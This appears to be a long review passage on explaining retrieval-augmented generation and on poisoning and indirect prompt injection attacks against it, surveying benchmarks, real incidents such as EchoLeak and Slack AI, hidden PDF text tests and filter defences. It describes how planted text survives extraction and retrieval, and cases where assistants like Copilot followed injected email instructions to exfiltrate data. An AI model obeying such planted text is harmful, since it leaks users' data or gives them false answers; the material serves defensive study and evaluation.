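The methods so far explain only the model that writes the answer. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* introduces RAG-E, a framework that also explains the search. RAG-E uses integrated gradients to give each word of a question or document a share of the similarity score. It replaces the words with a token that stands for an unknown word, then restores the original vectors in 100 small steps and adds up the gradients along the way. For the answer, RAG-E estimates each document's Shapley value from a sample of document subsets,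 with at most ten subsets per document.

The researchers gave ten documents per question to three answering models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, and compared their rankings of the documents with those of two search models. The search models relied heavily on nouns and names, much like a keyword search. The answering models tended to give a document either a lot of weight or almost none.

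- In 16.0 to 77.5% of questions, depending on the models and dataset, the document that the search ranked first was not among the three most influential for the answer.
- In 15.0 to 83.0%, the most influential document was not among the search's top three.

If the two rankings were unrelated, both figures would be 70%. On PopQA, a set of questions about facts from Wikidata, the influence rankings for Llama and Qwen were therefore no closer to the search ranking than chance. Gemma's figures were much lower, between 31.5% and 41.5%. The models may have known many of the PopQA answers already, or several documents may have contained the same fact, which would make the influence ranking fairly arbitrary.

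The researchers summarise the agreement in a score called WARG. They subtract the average search score of the unused documents from the average for those the model used, then divide by the largest possible difference. For three documents with search scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, WARG is 1 if the model used only the first, 0 if only the second, and −1 if only the third. High WARG scores were more common among answers that contained the correct information. But a low score doesn't show which component was wrong, since a model may have good reason to ignore a badly ranked document. The documents averaged only 50 to 90 words, so the figures may not hold for long manuals.

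### Comparing methods on equal amounts of text

Some published rankings of these methods are based on flawed metrics. Huang and Chan (2026) examined two common ones, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. Soft-NS keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score and measures how well the model's output is preserved. Soft-NC removes each word with that probability and measures how much the output changes. When a method gives higher scores overall, Soft-NS therefore keeps more text and Soft-NC removes more.

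On film reviews, the expected number of words kept ranged from 8 for one method to 80 for random scores. Random scores came second on Soft-NS, ahead of attention, integrated gradients and four other methods.

Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score s to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same average share of words π:

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of words. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01 keep one word on average. Taking square roots (α = 0.5) gives 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which keep 1.6 words on average and rank the words the same way.

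After the correction, random scores came last on Soft-NS for both models tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and no method was clearly best. On Soft-NC, the researchers' own method, Grad-ELLM, which multiplies attention by gradients at each step of the answer, had the highest average. It led the runner-up by 0.919 to 0.887 on one model and by 0.520 to 0.517 on the other. The larger lead depends on one dataset, BoolQ, without which Grad-ELLM would average 0.55 and plain attention 0.57. Most methods beat random scores only when π was above one half, so they did not reliably pick out a few decisive words.

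The tests used for ContextCite and AT2 don't have this flaw. The log-probability drop is measured after removing the same number of sentences for every method, and the linear datamodeling score uses random removals that don't depend on the attribution scores.

### What users of closed models can't run

Companies that offer a model only through an API don't give users its attention weights, gradients or hidden states. The methods in this section differ in how much of this information they need.

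| Method | Computation for each answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | Two runs, plus a backward pass per selected token | Model weights |
| AT2 | Less than half a run, after about 64,000 training runs | Model weights |
| ARC-JSD, ranking sentences | One run per sentence, plus one | All token probabilities for a fixed answer |
| ARC-JSD, locating components | Further comparisons inside the model | Model weights |
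| RAG-E, search | 100 gradient steps per text | Weights of the search model |
| RAG-E, answer | Up to ten runs per document | Token probabilities for a fixed answer |
| Grad-ELLM | A backward pass per answer token | Model weights |

A firm that combines an open search model with a closed answering model could still use the search half of RAG-E. The two methods that need only probabilities could in principle work through an API, but most services don't supply probabilities for text the user chooses.

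Another option is to give the context and the closed model's answer to an open model, and analyse the open model instead. Wang and colleagues do this with Llama-3.1-8B to trace answers from models such as GPT-5. Qi and colleagues avoided this in their tests against human labels, because analysing a model on an answer it wouldn't have written may not show how the original model produced it. If GPT-5 can give the P-40's torque from training and Llama can't, Llama will appear to depend on the torque table even though GPT-5 didn't need it.

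## How planted text reaches an answer

Planted text can change an answer only if it reaches the model. With the pump assistant, an attacker first has to get the text into a document that the firm loads. The extraction software then has to preserve it, the search has to retrieve it, the reranker has to keep it, and the model has to act on it. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the attack succeeds only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Many published success rates measure only the last step.

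Research on defences has concentrated on the later stages. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 135 papers by the first point at which the attack or defence acts. Of the 64 papers on attacks, 42 describe planting material before retrieval, but only 4 of the 56 papers on defences describe protecting the document store. Experts chose nearly all of these papers from 552 eligible ones, so the counts may not match the whole field, but the gap is wide.

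*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes planted documents that the search retrieves only when a question contains a certain trigger phrase. The attacker may want a wrong answer, an answer biased against a group of people, or private material from the document store.

### Entering a source and surviving extraction

Attackers can plant text most easily in public sources. Zou and colleagues, who developed the PoisonedRAG attack, mention that an attacker could edit Wikipedia, post fake news stories or host websites. They cite an estimate, which they call conservative, that someone could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. A company's private store of manuals is harder to reach, but an employee can add text to it, and so can a supplier whose bulletins the company loads without checking.

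Reading a document before loading it is not a sufficient check, because software may extract text that a person can't see. A PDF contains both instructions for drawing the page and machine-readable text for searching and copying, and the two don't have to match. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) tested the effect of such a mismatch with an algebra quiz.

The quiz had two versions that looked the same on the page, with five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. In the second version, the text layer also contained a sixth problem (a quadratic equation with the solutions 3 and 8) and several instructions to AI systems, including a request to name the model and its provider. Howard gave each version to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, in a fresh session and asked for a complete answer sheet.

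Both assistants solved the five problems and the challenge in the ordinary quiz. When given the altered quiz, they also solved the hidden sixth problem. Claude noted that this problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and included it for completeness. Codex solved it despite writing that it treated embedded notes to AI as content, not instructions. Neither assistant visibly followed the other hidden requests.

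Both assistants resisted text that looked like a command but accepted text that looked like part of the quiz. A hidden row in the pump manual's torque table would likewise look like part of the table. Howard ran each assistant only once per version and did not control how it read the PDF, so the test does not measure a failure rate.

Some extraction tools try to remove hidden text. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) describes a test in which one such tool, OpenDataLoader, removed text that matched its rules, such as text of near-zero size. Such filters look for signs that text is invisible, but they don't check whether the extracted words mean the same as the words on the page.

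A document's length can also matter. In the same study, Google's Gemini chat service appeared to read shorter PDFs as displayed on the page, which protected it from hidden text. At 120 pages, it behaved as if it were reading extracted text, and it was no longer protected. A firm that tests its assistant only on a short sample could therefore miss a problem that affects the full manual.

### PoisonedRAG's two conditions

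Text that survives extraction goes into the store with everything else. Zou and colleagues derived two conditions that a planted text P should meet if the system is to give the attacker's answer R to a question Q:

- Retrieval condition: P is among the k passages that the search returns for Q.
- Generation condition: the model answers R when P is the only passage in its context.

Meeting the second condition doesn't guarantee success, because the real context may also contain genuine passages. The two conditions can also conflict. A text that only repeated the technician's question would match the search very well but give the model no false torque value to report.

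The attacker in these experiments could not read the document store or query the answering model. In the harder, black-box setting, the attacker also had no access to the search model. In 2024, with Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the black-box attack produced the attacker's chosen answer for 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions. The attacker planted five texts per question in a store of 2,681,468 genuine texts. Five other attacks each succeeded on less than 70% of the questions.

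Five planted texts among 2.7 million can affect an answer because the model receives only the few passages that the search returns. If a system passes on five passages and all five are planted, the model receives no genuine evidence.

### The RSB benchmark

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 attacks and 7 defences under common conditions. Its benchmark, RSB, uses 100 questions for each category of attack, chosen so that the system doesn't give the attacker's answer without an attack. In the standard set-up, a search model called Contriever finds the five texts closest to the question and passes them to GPT-4o-mini.

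On Natural Questions, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded for 62% of questions, well below the 97% originally reported. PaLM 2 was no longer available, so the researchers used a different language model, which they think likely explains the difference. A simpler black-box attack, which plants an instruction instead of false evidence, reached 94%.

The researchers then made a medium and a large expansion of the store by adding more texts that contain the correct answer. The table gives attack success rates for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions. "White-box" means the attacker knows the search model's parameters.

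| Attack | Aim | Original store | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | Chosen answer | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Prompt injection, white-box | Chosen answer | 97% | 14% | 10% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | Chosen answer | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| JamInject | Refusal | 85% | 3% | 2% |
| JamOracle | Refusal | 87% | 5% | 4% |

The extra texts push planted passages out of the top five, and they give the model evidence against any that remain. CorruptRAG-AK, which tries to make each planted text as effective as possible, held up best. It still succeeded for 12 to 44% of questions on the large expansions of the five datasets.

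In the original store, the search usually found only one text with the correct answer. A firm with a single manual for each pump is probably in a similar position. Facts that appear in many places, as is common in financial reports, should be harder to corrupt. Giving the model more passages does not make up for a lack of repetition. On the original Natural Questions store, most attacks stayed effective however many passages the model received, because the extra ones were mostly irrelevant.

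All ten language models that Zhang and colleagues tested were vulnerable, although Claude resisted the attacks noticeably better than the others. Attacks worked less well in conversations with several turns because the system rewrote each question using the earlier dialogue, and the search no longer used the wording the attacker had prepared for. Systems that skipped retrieval when the model didn't need it were also less exposed.

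Some defences worked much better than others. Two detectors that look for unusual text lowered black-box PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions by no more than two percentage points. TrustRAG, which combines filtering with changes to how the system answers, cut it from 62% to 5%. Across all seven attacks meant to produce an answer chosen by the attacker, TrustRAG held the success rate to between 3 and 6%, but the system answered only 68 to 72% of the questions correctly, so about a quarter received neither the correct answer nor the attacker's. RSB uses existing attacks, not adaptive ones designed to defeat TrustRAG.

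JamInject and JamOracle are denial-of-service attacks, which make the system refuse to answer, for example by replying that it doesn't know. Some variants block only questions that contain a chosen phrase, such as a company's name. On Natural Questions, one of three such attacks succeeded for 99% of questions, another for 35% and the third for none. The last two success rates were lower than originally reported.

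Refusals were easier to prevent than false answers. InstructRAG, a defence that changes how the model handles retrieved passages, reduced the success rate of JamOracle's refusal attack from 87% to zero, but reduced that of PoisonedRAG's false-answer attack only from 62% to 57%.

### What realistic pipelines change

RSB includes a search, but many other studies give the planted text straight to the model. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues point out that search systems rarely retrieve ordinary injections in response to natural queries. They found that a determined attacker can overcome this obstacle in both RAG systems and agents.

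In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much planted text gets through each stage. They studied shopping assistants, where a seller might alter a product's description to get the model to recommend it. They took 200 queries for a keyword search and 200 for an embedding search from an Amazon dataset. Each search passed ten products to a reranker, which passed five to the model, and the model recommended three. The open model Qwen3-8B did both the reranking and the answering.

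For each query, the researchers altered the product the reranker had ranked tenth. Without the attack, this product would never have reached the model, so the success rate would have been zero.

The seven attacks belong to three families. An instruction override adds a fixed instruction to the description. In the LLM-driven attacks, a language model repeatedly revises the planted text. The gradient-based attacks use the target model's weights to search for effective tokens.

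The table gives percentages of all altered products, averaged over the two search methods. For the column headed "Recommended, search bypassed", the researchers put each product directly into the reranker's list. The last three columns track the products through the full pipeline.

| Attack | Family | Recommended, search bypassed | Retrieved in the top ten | Passed to the model | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
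| Instruction override | Fixed instruction | 43.5% | 59.3% | 20.5% | 14.8% |
| CORE-Review | LLM-driven | 55.0% | 92.3% | 61.3% | 46.8% |
| CORE-Reason | LLM-driven | 49.5% | 94.8% | 67.5% | 53.5% |
| TAP | LLM-driven | 56.8% | 88.3% | 43.0% | 40.3% |
| SRP | Gradient-based | 2.3% | 76.8% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| RAF | Gradient-based | 1.8% | 76.8% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| STS | Gradient-based | 1.3% | 71.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% |

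Dividing each rate by the one before it gives the chance of surviving that stage. For the instruction override, the result is

0.593 × 0.346 × 0.720 = 0.148

The search retrieved 59.3% of the altered products, the reranker passed on 34.6% of those, and the model recommended 72.0% of the products it received. Most products with the added instruction never reached the model, because the instruction had made their descriptions poorer matches for the query. For CORE-Reason, the three rates are 94.8%, 71.2% and 79.3%. Its text stays close to the query, so it did slightly better with the search than without it.

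The search method made little difference on the 55 queries common to both samples, except for CORE-Reason, which did better with embedding search. The reranker often helped the attacker. In a separate comparison with a fixed list of ten candidates, adding a reranker raised the average success rate by 16.5 percentage points, because it moved the altered products up the list. Keeping only the top five then lowered the rate by 4.6 points.

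When the researchers moved an altered product from sixth to tenth place in the input list, the reranker tended to favour it more, but the model recommended it less often. Testing the reranker or the model alone could therefore give a misleading picture of the whole system.

Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overstated the danger. Their figures support this for the instruction override and TAP, but less clearly for the other attacks. The search was not the main reason the gradient-based attacks failed. They succeeded in at most 13.5% of cases even when the researchers bypassed the search and gave the model the altered products directly, without a reranker.

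The results also depend on a product's starting position. For products originally ranked sixth, the average success rate over the seven attacks was about 33% with or without the search, and CORE-Reason's rate rose from 56.0% to 69.5% in the full pipeline.

The researchers also tested three off-the-shelf models that flag suspicious text (Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and Prompt Guard 2). All three rarely caught the two most effective attacks, CORE-Review and CORE-Reason. Llama Guard 4 did best against them, but its F1 was only 11.3% and more than half of its alarms were false. Prompt Guard 2 detected the instruction override well (95.6%) but scored 0.5% and 0% on the two CORE attacks. After the researchers trained a version of Prompt Guard 2 on examples of these attacks, it detected all seven.

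The study used one language model and one shopping dataset, and the system had access only to product titles and bullet points. Real shops can also use ratings and sales history, which a seller can't easily forge. A collection of technical manuals may have no comparable signals.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Despite these laboratory results, most recorded cases are either flaws that researchers reported before any known attack or crude attempts that did little or no known damage.

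In August 2024, Slack AI, an assistant in the workplace chat service Slack, had a flaw that could let attackers obtain data from private channels they didn't belong to. Willison (2024) describes the assistant as a RAG-style search over the messages and uploaded files that a user can access. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* explains how an attacker could exploit the flaw by posting instructions in a public channel. When another user asked a question, Slack AI could respond with a link that contained that user's private data. The data left Slack only if the user clicked the link.

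The attacker also needed an account in the same workspace, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*. Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor's post. The company said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data, in a statement included in Digital Trends' *Slack AI could be snooping in on your private conversations*.

EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could expose data to an attacker without the user clicking anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how researchers at Aim Security demonstrated it with an email. Copilot, which can search a firm's documents and messages, read the email, followed its instructions, retrieved other data and encoded them in a request that the attacker could observe. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out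 of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that the data at risk included chat histories, OneDrive documents and Teams conversations, and that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations exposed. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its own service, so customers had nothing to install. The company knew of no attack on a customer.

Researchers demonstrated a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. They reported it in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August. No victims are known in this case either, but with attacks of this kind that is weak evidence that there were none. The stolen data would have left from the agent's servers, so the user's browser and the firm's monitoring might have recorded nothing.

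Hidden prompts in research papers target reviewers who use a language model. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark for hidden instructions in PDFs, cites studies in which such text changed models' scores, decisions or written comments. These studies do not show that any journal accepted a paper because of hidden text. Because the problem lies in how each system converts files into text, patching one product would not solve it.

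In July 2026, a man representing himself in a Connecticut court used white three-point type to hide instructions to AI systems in a motion. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, reports that someone at the court noticed unusual white space in the document. The court doesn't use AI to process filings, so the instructions had no effect there. The man said he had been auditing the court's systems.

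The judge wrote that a filing depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". He revoked the man's electronic filing privileges, which SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) describes as probably the first US sanction for such an attempt. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) mentions an earlier case in a Brazilian labour court, where lawyers were fined for the same tactic. It adds that when other lawyers tested hidden instructions, some AI models pointed them out but others didn't.

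Google published a broader search in April 2026, using Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. The researchers searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, had Gemini classify the matches, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection.

The genuine cases included pranks, guidance for AI summaries, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A small number were attempts to steal data, and others were attempts to delete the user's files, mostly with simple methods. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't say how many there were, so the increase may be from a small base.

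Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares this scan with one by the security company Forcepoint, which found pages that instruct AI agents to make payments through PayPal or Stripe. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites, which it took as a sign of organised tooling.

Google's scan recorded what people had planted, but not whether any AI system followed it. The scan searched an archive of public web pages, which doesn't include the private email and workplace messages used in the EchoLeak and Slack AI demonstrations. It also left out most social media. Because it started from phrases typical of instructions, it was unlikely to find knowledge corruption, such as a page that lists the wrong torque for the P-40.

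## Filtering retrieved text and training models to ignore injected instructions

After a search retrieves planted text, a firm can defend against it by filtering the passages before the model reads them, or by using a model trained not to follow instructions found there. Filters also work with closed models, which users can't retrain. Both defences target instructions, so they offer little protection against knowledge corruption, such as a false torque table that contains no instructions.

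### What different filters examine

Meta's Prompt Guard is a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to separate hostile text from harmless text. The software splits a document into segments of up to 512 tokens, and the classifier gives each one a score between 0 and 1. If any segment scores above a threshold, usually 0.5, the software flags the document. The classifier doesn't receive the user's question.

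In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen classifiers on the records that software tools return to AI agents, such as calendar entries and bank transactions. Liu set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of harmless records. At these thresholds, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 (86M) caught 69.4% of the injected instructions in AgentDojo, a simulated office and banking environment, but only 10.4% in BIPIA, a benchmark where the instructions are hidden in emails, tables and answers about code.

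PIGuard, another classifier, had the opposite result, scoring 95.1% on BIPIA and 2.1% on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions from a third test, but as short prompts rather than inside tool records. PIGuard caught those 53 no more often than the nine missing from its training data (52.1% against 55.8%). Classifiers apparently learn what a whole input looks like, so one that scores well on a benchmark may still miss attacks in a firm's pump manuals. Prompt Guard 2's results in the shopping study described earlier were just as uneven.

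DataSentinel tests whether a passage can divert a language model from its task. It gives a separate model a small task with a known answer, such as repeating a secret code, followed by the passage. If the reply doesn't contain the code, DataSentinel flags the passage. Its developers fine-tuned this separate model against attacks designed to evade the filter, so that injected instructions would divert it more easily.

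Attention Tracker measures attention inside the answering model, so it needs the model's weights. It first identifies the attention heads whose attention shifts from the developer's instruction to an injected one during an attack. For each new input, it then measures how much attention these heads give to the developer's instruction and flags the input if the amount is low.

*LongPIBench*, from a separate group (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), tested nine filters on papers for peer review, CVs, email threads and code changes. GPT-5 generated 100 documents of each kind, ranging from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The planted text was written as if it came from someone in authority. The table gives the range across the four kinds of document.

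| Filter | What it examines | Harmless documents flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | The text | 0–4% | 37–98% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | The text | 41–95% | 0–5% |
| DataSentinel | Whether the text diverts a model | 54–100% | 0–14% |
| Attention Tracker | Attention to the developer's instruction | 23–43% | 0–21% |
| PIShield | The model's hidden states | 0% | 13–85% |

None of these filters would be usable on long documents as they stand, and the benchmark doesn't show why they fail. DataSentinel flagged every harmless paper, possibly because a long text can divert the test model even without an injection. Attention Tracker may fail because a longer document leaves less attention for the developer's instruction.

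MINE, a filter from November 2026, doesn't try to recognise attacks. Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, keep the text that is most relevant to the question and drop the rest. The software splits the fetched text into spans of at least 50 characters and turns the question and each span into vectors. All spans start with the same weight. In 20 steps, the software adjusts the weights to increase

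−½ ln(1 − s²) − 0.4 V

Here s is the cosine similarity between the question and the weighted average of the spans, and V measures how widely the spans are scattered around that average. The first term rewards relevance, rising from 0.02 at a similarity of 0.2 to 0.51 at 0.8. The second term penalises spans that don't fit with the others. The software then passes on the 5 spans with the highest weights from a short context, or the top 40 from a long one.

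Phan and colleagues tested MINE with three open models and five types of fixed attack. Without a defence, average attack success rates ranged from 70 to 87%. MINE reduced them to about 0.5% on short contexts and 0.4 to 1.6% on long ones, which averaged 4,032 words. Without an attack, MINE barely affected Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on short contexts (92.2%, compared with 92.5% without the filter). Keeping only the five spans most similar to the question worked less well, with an attack success rate of 7.6% for the same model. An attacker who knew how MINE works succeeded more often against that model with MINE in place, at 4.8% on short contexts and 23.2% on long ones.

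The splitting rule assumes ordinary prose, so in a table it may put the torque value and a planted instruction in the same span. The researchers also built the long contexts so that a single span was enough to answer each question. A question that needs two distant passages, like the earlier one about the M12 bolts, would be a harder test. As Phan and colleagues point out, false statements planted to answer a particular question are relevant to it. MINE therefore has no basis for dropping them.

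### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Manuals contain many instructions meant for the technician rather than the model, such as "Stop the pump before opening the casing." If a filter removes this sentence, the answer may omit a safety step. Such an error is a false positive, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a filter flags.

*InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, an early test for false positives. It has three sets of 113 harmless sentences, which contain one, two or three words that are common in attacks, depending on the set. Some newer safety models handle these sentences well. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), LLaDA-Guard flagged none of them, while Granite flagged 1.8% of those with one such word and 10.6% of those with three.

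Detectors that do well on ordinary test data can still flag harmless text about security. For *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) collected harmless prompts on security topics from public sources. A detector with an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data flagged about a third of them. For the three detectors that the researchers trained themselves, no threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging 10% or fewer of these prompts. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) describes a test on 2,386 harmless documents, such as security reports that quote or discuss attacks. A simple word-based classifier flagged 51.9% of them, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model (22M) flagged 21.3%.

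Contracts, like manuals, consist largely of directives. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, ran eleven classifiers on 683 private and 510 public contracts. Two of them flagged more than 90% of the contracts in each collection. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 model flagged none, but it also caught almost no attacks. Five simple search patterns flagged two harmless contracts and caught 22% of the attacks, and no classifier both flagged fewer harmless contracts and caught more attacks.

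A further test used 504 generated sentences to find what the classifiers respond to. Adding a stock phrase about disregarding earlier instructions raised the average score given by Prompt Guard 2 (86M) from 0.04 to 0.94. The sentence's request had almost no effect on the score. Surrounding text can also hide an attack. ProtectAI v1 flagged three of four planted instructions when given them alone, but only 2% of the contracts that contained them.

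General-purpose models did much better when the researchers asked them to judge the target and effect of each instruction. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged no harmless contracts and scored every altered contract above its original. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly flagged 1.7% of the private contracts and 5.0% of the public ones. It also flagged more than 80% of the contracts to which the researchers had added a harmless note for an AI reviewer. Having Opus recheck only the contracts Haiku flagged eliminated both kinds of false alarm on the private contracts and cost less than a sixth as much as using Opus for everything. This combination caught 90% of the attacks, which were all fixed in advance.

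Formatting can trigger false alarms even when the text contains no commands. In Liu's study, PIGuard gave the highest possible score to a message confirming a password change. It flagged 29.5% of the harmless AgentDojo records, enough to interrupt 59.8% of the tasks. Removing markup from software documentation lowered PIGuard's false positive rate on it from 24.6% to 5.6%, so a firm should probably remove markup from its manuals before filtering them.

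A filter can also use the question to interpret a passage. An instruction to delete earlier output is normal in a disk utility's manual but suspicious in a news story. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) trained a model with about 0.5 billion parameters to classify the question and passage together. On 120 pairs that placed the same sentence in a harmless and a hostile setting, the model classified both versions correctly 75% of the time, compared with 9% for Prompt Guard 1. On a broader test set, it flagged 2.6% of harmless passages, while Prompt Guard 1 flagged 69%.

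The same language model generated both Rai's training data and the test data, which favours the new filter. On the broader set, the filter did almost as well when it wasn't given the question, so the question seems to help mainly with ambiguous sentences. As expected, the filter was no use against false statements and caught only 2 of 300 passages from the PoisonedRAG attack.

Published rates for Prompt Guard differ enormously:

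| Harmless text | Version | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tool records (AgentDojo) | 2 (86M) | 0.6% |
| Contracts (private; public) | 2 (86M) | 1.0%; 0.2% |
| Documents that quote or discuss attacks | 2 (22M) | 21.3% |
| Long papers, CVs, emails and code | 2 | 41–95% |
| Contracts (private; public) | 1 (86M) | 17.4%; 6.1% |
| Generated passages for a RAG system | 1 (86M) | 69.0% |

Length alone can't explain the high figures for version 2, because many contracts are long too. One difference is that Heimann and colleagues cut the contracts into segments, as Meta recommends, while the main LongPIBench tests apparently gave each filter the whole document. No one has tested both procedures on the same manuals.

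Training detectors on harmless text that looks like an injection can reduce false alarms. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states. Standard probes flagged 92 to 98% of harmless text formatted like an injection. Adding such text to the training data, labelled as harmless, cut this to 3 to 16%. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the probes still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. These results are for applications included in the probes' training data. Shire and Kim also added harmless look-alikes, but this mostly removed false alarms on test prompts similar to the additions, and removed far fewer on prompts from public sources.

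*Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution* (2026) reports that its filter dropped only 4 of 186 web pages that instruct human readers, or 2.2%. But all 186 pages came from eight templates, so they varied far less than a collection of manuals would.

### What a 1% false positive rate means

Even 1% is too high if attacks are rare. Suppose a store contains a million passages and one in 10,000 is malicious, which makes 100. A filter with a false positive rate of 1% flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless passages. If it catches 82% of the malicious ones, the best result in Liu's AgentDojo test at this rate, the share of flagged passages that are malicious is

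82 / (82 + 9,999) ≈ 0.8%

The filter produces about 122 false alarms for each real one. Even if it caught every attack, only 1.0% of its alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.008%, or one in 12,000 harmless passages.

Confirming such a low false alarm rate takes a very large test. Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms on 1,533 harmless records from τ-bench, a customer service simulation. Even if those records are typical, this result only shows that the rate is probably below 0.2%.

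False alarms also add up when a question retrieves several passages. If the filter's errors are independent, it wrongly removes at least one of five harmless passages 4.9% of the time, and at least one of 20 harmless passages 18% of the time. If the firm rejects a whole manual whenever any segment raises an alarm, a harmless manual with 100 segments has a 63% chance of being rejected.

A rate of one injected page in 10,000 may be too high for the open web. A study that Rai cites found injected instructions on 11,700 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one in 100,000. At that rate, fewer than one in 1,000 alarms would be real. But an attacker can write a passage to match particular questions, so planted text may be far more common among retrieved passages than in the store as a whole.

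### Marking untrusted text and ranking instructions

Spotlighting marks the retrieved text so that the model can tell it apart from the instructions. The developer puts delimiters around the text, inserts a special character between its words, or encodes it, and uses the prompt to tell the model to treat the marked text as data.

Phan and colleagues found that the version with delimiters lowered average attack success rates from 70–87% to 57–74% on short contexts and 52–62% on long ones. Sandwiching, which repeats the user's question after the passages, worked better on average, with rates of 25–62% across both lengths. With either method, the model still has to choose between the attacker's text and the legitimate prompt. On LongPIBench, neither method brought the rate below 90% for any kind of document.

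Training can make that choice more reliable. Developers can teach the model an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, then any in fetched text. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranking one.

StruQ separates the instruction from the data with reserved markers and removes any copies of them from the data, so that an attacker can't imitate them. It then fine-tunes the model on examples with an instruction planted in the data, where the correct answer responds only to the real instruction. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers to the same attacked input, making the answer that follows the legitimate instruction more likely and the one that follows the planted instruction less likely. These methods come close to the separate fields that Willison hoped for, but the model only learns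 the separation from examples.

Attacks on Meta SecAlign 8B, which builds on Llama 3.1 8B, succeeded 0 to 1% of the time on three benchmarks with short inputs. On LongPIBench, Liu and colleagues measured an average success rate of 78%, compared with 98% without a defence. They write that they used the same attack on all four benchmarks, but the LongPIBench averages match their separate results for the authority attack, which is generally stronger. The longer documents may therefore account for only part of the difference between benchmarks. They also caution that the 70B version may do better.

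### What the laboratories report

Leading laboratories now train their models to resist prompt injection and publish some results in system cards, the documents released with new models. These results mean little unless readers know how many attempts the attacker had.

VentureBeat reports results from February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. In a coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attacks would have succeeded in practically all cases by then, so some cases must have been much harder to attack than others.

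Later models did better. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the card, gives an attack success rate of 0.41% for Fable 5 in coding, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If the 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, every attempt failed in almost all scenarios. But if it is the share of attempts that succeeded, and attempts are independent, an attacker would succeed at least once in about 56% of scenarios.

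Google combines several defences. Gavish (2026) explains in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the company records new attacks, generates variants of them, and uses these to retrain its filters and Gemini. Gavish says the training has lowered attack success rates but gives no figures. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues note in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) that attacks carried over from a public Gray Swan competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

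Defences that withstand fixed attacks often fail against attackers who can adapt to them. In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues tested Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios with its external defences switched off. The model resisted attack in 87% of the scenarios when the attacker had 150 attempts and in 66% when the attacker had 320.

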